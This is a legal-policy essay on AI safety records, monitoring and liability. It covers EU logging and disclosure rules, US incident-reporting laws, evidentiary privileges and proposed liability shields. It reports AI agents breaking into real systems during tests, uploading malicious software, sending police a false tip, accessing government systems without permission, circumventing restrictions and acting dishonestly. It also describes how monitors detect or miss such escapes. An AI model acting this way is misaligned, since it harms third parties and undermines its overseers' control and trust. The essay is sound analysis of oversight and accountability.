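Privacy is often a real reason to delete records, and in Europe it can be a legal duty. EU data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data for longer than they need, so an AI company can't store every conversation forever in case someone sues. The right to have data erased has an exception for data needed in legal claims, but it is less clear how that exception applies to a lawsuit in New York. Many companies will want to delete records both to protect users' privacy and to protect themselves in court. Under Rule 37(e), a judge considers whether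 a company intended to deprive an opponent of evidence, but the rule doesn't specify how to treat mixed motives.

### European rules that require records

Rules on deletion do little about records that a company never made, but a law can require companies to make them. The American statute on child sexual abuse material does this in a limited way by requiring a provider that files a report to preserve its contents for a year. The EU's AI Act has broader logging rules, but they cover only systems classed as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

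Article 12 of the Act requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

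These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so these three articles normally don't require its developer to store any classifier scores. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already document serious incidents, but that doesn't require them to log every flag.

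The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a different reason to keep records. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software and AI. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, but under Article 9, an injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and take account of trade secrets.

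If the company doesn't comply with a disclosure order, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and the injured person must still prove the damage. Suppose a bereaved family obtains an order for the self-harm scores on their son's account and the company refuses to produce them. The family no longer has to prove what was wrong with the chatbot, which could be the most difficult and expensive part of the case. If the scores are moderately bad, handing them over may cost the company less than refusing.

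Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's "disposal", so a company that never stored the scores has arguably withheld nothing. The family could still ask the court to presume a defect because technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove one, but they would first have to show that a defect was likely. The Directive closes much of this gap for high-risk systems, because courts also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging. For an ordinary chatbot, the Directive discourages the company from hiding logs much more than it encourages the company to keep them.

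## What changes when the monitor watches the AI and not the user?

A flag on a user's message concerns someone the developer doesn't control. Developers also run monitors on their own models' actions and store the results as monitor verdicts. If a verdict shows that a model broke into a stranger's computer during a test, the developer can't blame a user, because it built the model and arranged the test.

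### What the monitors record

AI companies increasingly use their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, visiting websites and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors tests as they run and detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors check transcripts afterwards, but before the summer of 2026 Anthropic generally ran them on only a sample of its evaluations.

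The transcript behind a monitor's verdict typically contains the task, the commands the model ran, the results, and the model's written reasoning. It is usually better evidence than a flagged chat because it records what the model did. A threat in a chat log shows that a user talked about violence, but a plaintiff must still prove what the user did next.

The AI's written reasoning is harder to use as evidence, because it looks like a statement of intent but may not be reliable. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, apparently believing that the targets were simulated. In September Anthropic revised that explanation. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and it regretted relying on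 what Claude said it believed. A plaintiff could show a jury both of Anthropic's statements.

Monitors and their reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic tested new offline monitors on the July incidents and found that the monitors would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and 15 systems installed it. A separate Anthropic check of its training environments found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. As with flags on users, a wrong dismissal is harder to defend in court than an unread flag.

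The number of flags can mislead as badly here as it does with users. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage. The scan found four serious incidents across seven runs, or about one run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. A lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that Anthropic had 9.2 million flags, but those flags marked only signs of internet access, such as web addresses.

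### Why it is harder to blame a user

The neighbour in the earlier example had to persuade a court that an AI company must protect strangers from its users. Someone has an easier task if the company's own AI agent damages their property, because the ordinary duty of care already covers physical harm from the company's own conduct. That duty may not help an organisation whose data the agent only copied, because courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

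Section 230 is also a weaker defence, because the developer's own model produces the harmful text or command. Causation is simpler to show, because no user makes an independent decision between the model's output and the injury.

A developer may still be able to blame a testing partner. The same outside partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two organisations. In a separate evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in that evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both cases, a court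 might divide responsibility between the developer and the tester.

If a customer runs the agent, the developer can again put part of the blame on the user, by arguing that the customer gave the agent a reckless task or access to systems it didn't need. The same transcript would help to settle the argument, because it contains the customer's instructions.

A monitor's flags from one run can also matter in lawsuits about other runs. Every copy of a model shares the same weights, so misbehaviour in a test is evidence of what the model might do for a customer, whereas a flag on one user is poor evidence about the next. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. A million completions could still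 include almost 100 cases of circumvention and one or two of clear dishonesty. Such figures could support a failure-to-warn claim.

### From the log to the complaint

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes milder misbehaviour than the July incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions, including some on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal.

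One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. In a lawsuit, those instructions would show that Anthropic foresaw some risks but failed to foresee this one.

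In June, OpenAI's models accessed the websites of four Australian government agencies without permission. In the most serious case, an internal test model couldn't find figures on skin medicine spending, so it broke into a Medicare statistics service and took internal files and login credentials, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said its models took no individual patient or crime records from any agency.

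| Stage | Claude's false tip | OpenAI's access to Australian systems |
|---|---|---|
| The model acts | 18 July | June |
| The company finds out | 28 September | mid-August |
| The company tells the agency | 7 October | 10, 18 and 24 September |
| The company publishes its account | 9 October | 28 September |
| Public reaction | Police call the delay "unacceptable" | Parliament questions OpenAI on 6 October |

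Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date on which Anthropic found the tip, citing a local television station. If that date is right, Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police but didn't know about the tip for the first 72. Faster reporting could have saved at most nine days. Finding the tip earlier would have required a monitor to examine the run in July and someone to read the result.

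Public criticism didn't separate the delay in detecting the tip from the delay in reporting it. The police objected to the time taken for "detecting and reporting" it. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, described a failure to inform the police for months, wording that suggests Anthropic knew all along. In effect, critics counted from the day the transcript entered the logs, a standard closer to constructive knowledge than actual knowledge. The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it never reached investigators, and the police found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

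OpenAI's delay is harder to excuse, because much of it came after discovery. OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell the first two agencies and about 40 days to tell the last. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the notification went to a general email address. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then revealed the Medicare breach at a press conference before OpenAI published its own account. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Parliament, "We also should have handled our response better."

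Anthropic gave a better answer at the same hearing, saying that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). A company that had deleted its transcripts could have said only that it didn't know of any such interactions.

### Which incidents must a developer report?

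California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally intensive models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law covers four kinds:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
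- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

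California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't obtain one by asking the state. The Office may share them with other parts of government, and from 2027 it must publish anonymised annual summaries. The exemption doesn't stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its copy in discovery.

None of the incidents described above clearly meets California's definition. Nobody is known to have been killed or injured, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in the four cases it assessed. The law would probably not have required either company to disclose the conduct that brought it the most criticism.

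New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought its definition of an incident close to California's, but the act allows only 72 hours to report one. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives specific deadlines for a first report:

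| Event involving the model | Deadline after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code's cybersecurity category fits the 2026 break-ins better than anything in California's list. It's uncertain whether the duty applies to a break-in outside Europe by an unreleased model. A separate rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems. In the United States, the White House has also told AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

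### When does an unread verdict start the clock?

California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and the European code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. In ordinary language, a company hasn't discovered something that only its software has flagged. Treating weak verdicts as discoveries would also be unworkable, since Anthropic would have made 9.2 million of them in one scan. But if only human reading counts, a company can postpone its deadline indefinitely by leaving flagged items unread.

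Lawmakers could have started the reporting deadline when a developer should have known of an incident, even if it didn't. American health-privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". SB 53 has no such phrase, which suggests that its deadline starts only when a developer actually finds out about an incident. New York's original bill was closer to the health rule. Its 72-hour reporting deadline ran from when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one had occurred. According to the governor's summary, the amended law instead counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, which gives the developer more time to investigate.

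The Philadelphia tip almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident, but its dates show how much meeting a reporting deadline depends on when the period starts. A 15-day period starting on 18 July would have ended on 2 August, eight weeks before Anthropic found the tip. If the period had started on 28 September, Anthropic's notice to the police would have met the deadline with six days to spare, but it would have missed a 72-hour deadline, which would have expired on 1 October. OpenAI would have missed both deadlines even if the periods had started in mid-August.

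When the reporting clock starts may depend on the monitor. If a real-time classifier blocks an action and alerts an engineer, the clock plausibly starts with the alert, because the company designed the system to tell a person at once. A verdict from an overnight scan probably doesn't start the clock until someone reads it. An intermediate case is a company that leaves a verdict unread for a month, even though its own tests show that such verdicts are right 95% of the time. A regulator would have a good argument that the company chose not to discover the incident, though little in the text of SB 53 supports that argument.

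A developer with only 72 hours to report an incident will sometimes file an account that its later findings contradict, and a plaintiff can use the contradiction to attack the developer's credibility. Anthropic needed about six weeks to replace its first explanation of the July incidents, and it said that explanation was weak partly because it had wanted to disclose quickly.

### Would developers look less, or publish less?

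Under the earlier model of incentives, legal exposure should deter developers less from monitoring their own agents than from monitoring users, because a developer has far more control over its agent than over a violent stranger. It can block a command, end the task or retrain the model. Monitoring is still expensive. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, on reviewing its agents' activity.

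Publishing the results is a separate decision, and the incentives for it are worse. Several of the states suing OpenAI already cite its public admissions about misbehaving agents, and research can provide even better evidence. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and that two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. The 30% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the scenario was designed to provoke the behaviour. But anyone whom one of those models later injures can use it to argue that Anthropic knew about the behaviour, while a company that had never run the experiment would have no such figure to explain.

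Legal risk could also affect how companies word their reports. Anthropic called its models' conduct reckless, and a legal finding of recklessness can increase what a defendant has to pay. Anthropic was describing the models, not its managers, but a lawyer reviewing the next report might prefer a blander term, such as "out-of-scope action". That would protect the company, but other researchers would learn less from the report.

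Press coverage can penalise the more thorough company too. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept searching, and PYMNTS ran the headline *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Suppose two developers each have 100 similar incidents in their logs. One examines every transcript and reports all 100. The other examines a random 1% and reports the one incident it would expect to find. The careful developer looks 100 times worse unless both publish how many transcripts they examined.

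So far, both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept disclosing incidents. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search in July. After the attack, OpenAI also reviewed old training runs and found the Australian cases. According to Fortune, it disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff.

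Some of these disclosures were only partly voluntary, because staying silent would have been risky. The Philadelphia police already had a copy of the false tip, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own report about Mythos 5 before Anthropic analysed the runs. Disclosures about problems that outsiders couldn't have seen are better evidence that a company is willing to publish. For example, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which could teach them to hide it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also admitted a setting had switched off both its biological-weapons filters and their logging for about 133 million exchanges with contractors.

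Neither of those admissions identified an injured person who might sue, so they don't show what a company would do with a finding that outsiders couldn't see and that would be expensive in court. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it publishes the criteria, its lawyers will have a harder time withholding a single damaging case, because an outside investigator such as METR could check the logs against the criteria.

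## Should the law shield safety records from use in court?

Lawmakers who want AI companies to look for danger can penalise the ones that don't, or they can promise that nobody will use a company's findings against it. In the earlier model of incentives, that promise would remove *K*, the added liability for a recorded case that the company failed to act on. But it would also prevent the neighbour in the opening example from using the violence score, which may be the strongest evidence in the lawsuit.

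### Five kinds of protection

| Protection | How it works | What the neighbour could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from evidence | The judge keeps the record from the jury and may also exempt it from discovery | Sue and rely on other evidence |
| Confidential reporting | An outside body receives a report and keeps it secret | Sue and demand the company's own records |
| Defence for problems found and fixed | A company that finds and corrects a violation escapes liability for it | Sue if the company found the problem and left it |
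| Presumption of due care | The court assumes that a company was careful if it met a set standard | Sue and use the records to prove otherwise |
| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim | Nothing, unless an exception applies |

Lawmakers can combine these, as Congress did when it gave banks both confidentiality and immunity for their suspicious-activity reports.

AI companies already benefit from Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the defendant was negligent or its product defective. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police around the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The rule would probably stop the families from presenting any of those changes made after the shooting as an admission that the old criteria were careless. They could still obtain documents about the changes in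 discovery and use them for another purpose, such as showing that looser criteria were feasible, if OpenAI disputed that.

A similar split applies to plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, publishes a report with its conclusions on the probable cause of each crash. Victims can't use that report in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use the investigators' factual reports. The wreckage, the recordings and the maintenance history also remain available to both sides.

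### Confidential reporting in aviation

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the details that could identify anyone, returns the part of the form with the name on it to the reporter as a receipt, and passes the lessons to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator may not use these reports to penalise anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

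The FAA can still act on a violation it discovers in another way, but it will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and had no violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that shows a lack of competence.

The system has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod. More than 90% of enforcement cases against pilots with a NASA report qualified for the waiver, according to *Legal Briefing* from AOPA, a pilots' association. These figures show that pilots trust the arrangement, but not how many crashes it has prevented.

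Trout and colleagues want NIST, the US standards agency, to run a similar voluntary and anonymous database for AI incidents, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe ones. Such a database could spread useful lessons, for example that a certain way of phrasing threats as fiction gets past several companies' classifiers. But it would do little to reduce a company's legal exposure. NASA can keep a pilot's report confidential because it usually retains nothing that identifies the pilot, whereas an AI company that reported a missed threat would still have the conversation and the classifier's score in its own logs. A database that followed NASA's rules would also exclude cases in which somebody was hurt.

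In another airline programme, employees report problems to their employer and the FAA in exchange for lenient treatment, and these reports have ended up in court. In August 2006, a Comair flight tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The victims' lawyers asked for the airline's employee reports to find out whether managers had known of unsafe conditions (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

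Comair replied that without a privilege the programme would "wither and die". The judge rejected this argument in February 2008 and ordered the airline to hand over the reports, with limits on who could see them. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) explains that the relevant statute restricted what the FAA could release to the public but gave airlines no protection in lawsuits. The judge wrote that if disclosure to victims endangered safety, Comair should ask the FAA or Congress to change the rules. But another federal judge had recognised a limited privilege for this kind of material in *In re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on Dec. 20, 1995* (Marcus, 1997), after American Airlines refused to produce 23 documents from its programme.

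The Regional Airline Association said the Comair ruling threatened one of the FAA's most important safety programmes, AIN (2008) reported. In 2012 Congress stopped the FAA from releasing the programme's reports under the public-records law, but it didn't give airlines a privilege to withhold them from crash victims in court. Airlines still run the programme. When some pilots' versions lapsed around 2008, including the one at American, the main dispute was whether managers could discipline pilots who reported. Pilots may worry much more about losing their jobs than about their airline's liability. The association's prediction looks exaggerated, although nobody can count the reports that employees decided not to write.

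### The Patient Safety Act

Hospitals have the protection that Comair wanted. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports and analyses of its mistakes to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects such material and advises on it. The material is then privileged in federal and state courts, with narrow exceptions.

The Act doesn't cover a patient's medical record, or information the hospital keeps separately from its reporting system. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose. The patient's lawyer can obtain the chart, which shows the dose, and can question the nurse under oath. The lawyer can't obtain the later analysis in which the hospital concluded that two drugs had almost identical labels and that the pharmacy had ignored a complaint about them. The lawyer can still ask for the complaint itself if it exists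 as an ordinary email.

Courts have disagreed about whether the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects records that hospitals create both for the Act's reporting system and for another purpose. In Tibbs v. Bunnell (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the Act to withhold the kind of incident report that state rules required it to keep. Florida's highest court took a similar view in Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017). A federal appeals court was more protective in 2024, holding in In re BayCare Medical Group that the Act can protect a record even if the hospital didn't create it solely for the reporting system.

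In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those considered it valuable. This is better evidence that hospitals like the arrangement than that patients are safer. It also doesn't show how many hospitals would have done the same analysis without a privilege.

A version of the Act for AI companies would probably protect less than they hope. Classifier scores resemble a patient's chart, because the company creates them to run its service whether or not it reports to anyone. Incident reports required by California's SB 53 would resemble the state-mandated reports in Kentucky and Florida. The strongest candidate for protection would be a voluntary study of why the classifier or the reviewers missed an attack.

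### The privilege that most courts refused

Companies have also asked judges to create a general privilege for honest self-examination. The idea dates from Bredice v. Doctors Hospital (1970), in which the estate of a dead patient asked to see the minutes of staff meetings about his care. A federal court in Washington refused, because the judge thought doctors would stop criticising each other's work if their comments could be used in a malpractice case.

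Most courts have since rejected this "self-critical analysis" privilege or kept it very narrow. In 1990 the US Supreme Court unanimously refused a related privilege for universities' confidential reviews of professors, partly because it doubted that disclosure would make reviewers much less candid.

Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises (1992) is probably the closest precedent for AI monitoring. An injured sailor wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before the accident. The federal appeals court in California set out four conditions for the privilege, if it existed at all:

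- the document comes from a party's critical analysis of itself
- the public has a strong interest in the free flow of such information
- disclosure would reduce that flow
- the party wrote the document expecting confidentiality and kept it confidential.

The court held that routine reviews before an accident don't qualify for protection, because companies have many other reasons to carry them out, including avoiding the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Most of the people interviewed about data breaches took a similar view of network tests.

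A safety classifier is even more routine than a ship's safety committee, because it runs on every message and its output doesn't depend on who might read it. The argument that disclosure discourages candour therefore applies to the people who read the flags and discuss what went wrong, but hardly at all to the flags themselves.

### The Texas and Colorado defences

Two American states have tried to reward AI companies that find their own violations. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects a defendant from being found liable if it discovers a violation through testing, feedback from others, or following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework, such as NIST's. Monitoring live conversations would fit best under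 internal review, so a company would also have to comply with such a framework to use the defence for violations found that way.

The clause doesn't require the company to fix what it discovers. A separate provision gives a company 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies it. The bill's sponsor, Giovanni Capriglione, was describing this second provision when he said companies will avoid penalties "as long as they fix the problem", according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. Read literally, the discovery defence is more generous, because a company could find a violation in testing, leave it uncorrected and still avoid penalties.

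The defence has limited effect because the law forbids very little. The law applies to a chatbot that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and it is hard to see how a company could learn through testing that it had intended this. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct. The defence doesn't affect the neighbour's negligence claim, which doesn't depend on this law.

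The Texas law also lets the attorney general demand safety records from a company after a complaint, including a description of its monitoring after release, the measures it uses to judge its system's performance, and the limitations it knows about. Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the state limited its power to punish companies but expanded its power to investigate them.

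Colorado's version was better designed, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or lend to. It would have given a company a defence if the company discovered a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, corrected it, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The defence would have applied only when the attorney general sued, and the law would not have affected anyone else's claims.

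Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than two months before the original law was due to take effect, according to Byte Back (2026). The new law drops the defence. It also drops the duty of care, the presumption that a compliant company had met that duty, and the requirement to report discrimination to the attorney general, as the comparison of the two versions in Rice's *SB 189* (2026) shows. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defence matters less than it appears to, because the remaining duties are clearer and companies have less need of a defence.

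Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, if it can be corrected. This provision ends in 2030. The attorney general can skip the 60 days if a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

The change reverses a company's incentive to look for problems. Under the old law, a company earned its defence by finding the problem before the state did. Under the new one, a company that never looked gets 60 days to fix the problem, while a company whose emails show that it had noticed the problem might not. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, which limits how far they can exploit this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

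### Certification in exchange for protection

Several states already protect companies from private lawsuits over data breaches if they had good security. Ohio gives such companies a defence against negligence and similar claims, and Connecticut generally spares them punitive damages, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches*. To get this protection, a company has to show what security it had, so it has a reason to keep records.

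*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes broader legal protection for AI developers. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and passed would be immune from negligence and similar claims over harm caused by users who misuse its models. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that good governance might include, so passing could depend on running a classifier.

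Ball's main argument is that AI is a platform technology, like the phone network. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Ball thinks making AI developers pay for everything people do with machine intelligence would be unworkable and would leave juries setting technical standards case by case. The comparison with phones is imperfect because a phone company doesn't listen for threats, keep a score for each call, or produce half of the conversation.

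The immunity wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm caused by a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes a test and attacks strangers. The organisation that certified a developer could withdraw the certificate. If the government revoked that organisation's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. This rule is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier. Ball also offers milder variants, including a presumption that certified developers took reasonable care.

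Certification wouldn't keep safety records out of court. To overcome the immunity it provides, the Tumbler Ridge families would try to prove recklessness, and their best evidence would be the notes of the investigators who allegedly recommended calling the police. They would request the same documents as they do now but would have to prove more with them. A certified company would probably win early against weaker claims, such as one based on a single unread flag.

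A certificate can also go out of date. Ball observes that companies update their models almost weekly, so an annual audit might examine one version out of 50. He would therefore certify the company's practices rather than a particular model, which helps if the practices are stable. But a company could raise its flagging threshold or cut its review team the day after the auditors left. The immunity would be much safer if it lapsed whenever the company made such changes without telling the auditor. SB 813, a California bill based on the same idea as Ball's proposal, stalled in 2025.

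### Would less liability produce better monitoring?

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* (2026), law professor Jess Miers and law student Ray Yeh make the most direct argument for protecting AI companies. They note that more than a million people a week use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. If a company faces a lawsuit over any conversation that ends badly, they argue, it will send everyone to a crisis line at the first mention of sadness or cut the conversation off, which can shame people or push them towards places where nobody is watching. They also argue that the company will invest less in detecting suicidal users, because detection creates legal risk. They suggest considering a liability shield similar to Section 230.

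Miers and Yeh's evidence that chatbots help is suggestive. In a study of more than 1,000 users of the chatbot Replika, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those found it helpful. But these results are self-reports, and they don't show that liability reduces investment in detection. To support that claim, Miers and Yeh rely mainly on social media companies, which responded to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussions of suicide. OpenAI has added safeguards since the Raine family sued, including alerts to parents. This is some evidence against their prediction, although nobody knows what OpenAI would have built without the lawsuits.

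The history of Section 230 supports both sides. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post partly because it moderated its message boards, which suggested that a service could reduce its legal risk by moderating nothing. Congress passed Section 230 the next year. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that chatbot companies now face the same problem and need the same solution. Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act is narrower. A platform does not lose its liability protection solely because it searches for illegal content in good faith.

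American courts then extended Section 230 to companies that knew about a problem. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), Kenneth Zeran had complained repeatedly about hoax advertisements that carried his phone number. The appeals court held that the company was immune anyway. It reasoned that if services were liable for problems they had notice of, a service that investigated its own users would find more problems and face more lawsuits.

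That reasoning precisely describes the dilemma over safety classifiers, but the resulting rule also protects a company that does nothing. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend allegedly used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than 1,000 strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said that he and others complained to Grindr about 100 times and received only automatic replies, but a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit in 2019. If chatbot companies had the same immunity, the woman who told OpenAI that one of its users was stalking her might have no claim either.

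### Federal proposals

Congress hasn't decided whether AI companies should have more protection or less. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers immunity for errors their products make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model and keep it up to date. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or a teenager's conversations with a consumer chatbot. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems.

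Neither bill would create a privilege for classifier records, and neither appears to have become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. A presidential order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Those challenges could affect state duties to monitor as well as state protections.

### What victims would lose

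The strongest objection to a shield is that safety records often contain evidence families can't get elsewhere. Adam Raine's parents found his conversations on his devices, but Jonathan Gavalas's father probably couldn't have learned from a phone that Google had put 38 flags on the account. The people of Tumbler Ridge had neither the conversations nor the flags. If the law shielded both, a family might not discover that it had a case.

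*The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (2023), an article on the website of a law firm that represents crash victims, observes that in Lexington, too, important new evidence first came out in pretrial discovery. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the point is hard to dispute, because companies rarely volunteer documents that show what their managers knew.

A shield can also reduce the pressure to act on what monitoring finds. Although *K* discourages a company from recording a danger, it also gives the company a reason to deal with any danger it has recorded. If the company could keep its flags secret, it would have less to fear from leaving them unanswered. If only one channel is secret, lawyers will route as much as possible through it. Google's misuse of attorney-client privilege is an example, and similar concerns arose when hospitals tried to withhold incident reports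 that state law required.

A confidentiality order like the one in the Comair case avoids some of these problems by giving victims the evidence while keeping it from competitors and the public. But it does little to reassure a company about liability, and other families may never learn of a danger that the first case exposed.

Another answer is to pay victims regardless of who knew what. Ball notes that only about half of the money from American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A similar fund could compensate the neighbour even if every flag stayed secret. Companies would need another incentive to be careful, perhaps a charge based on the harm linked to each one's product. The fund would also have to determine which attacks a chatbot helped to cause, which is much harder than determining whether a vaccine caused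 a reaction.

### A shield or a duty to monitor?

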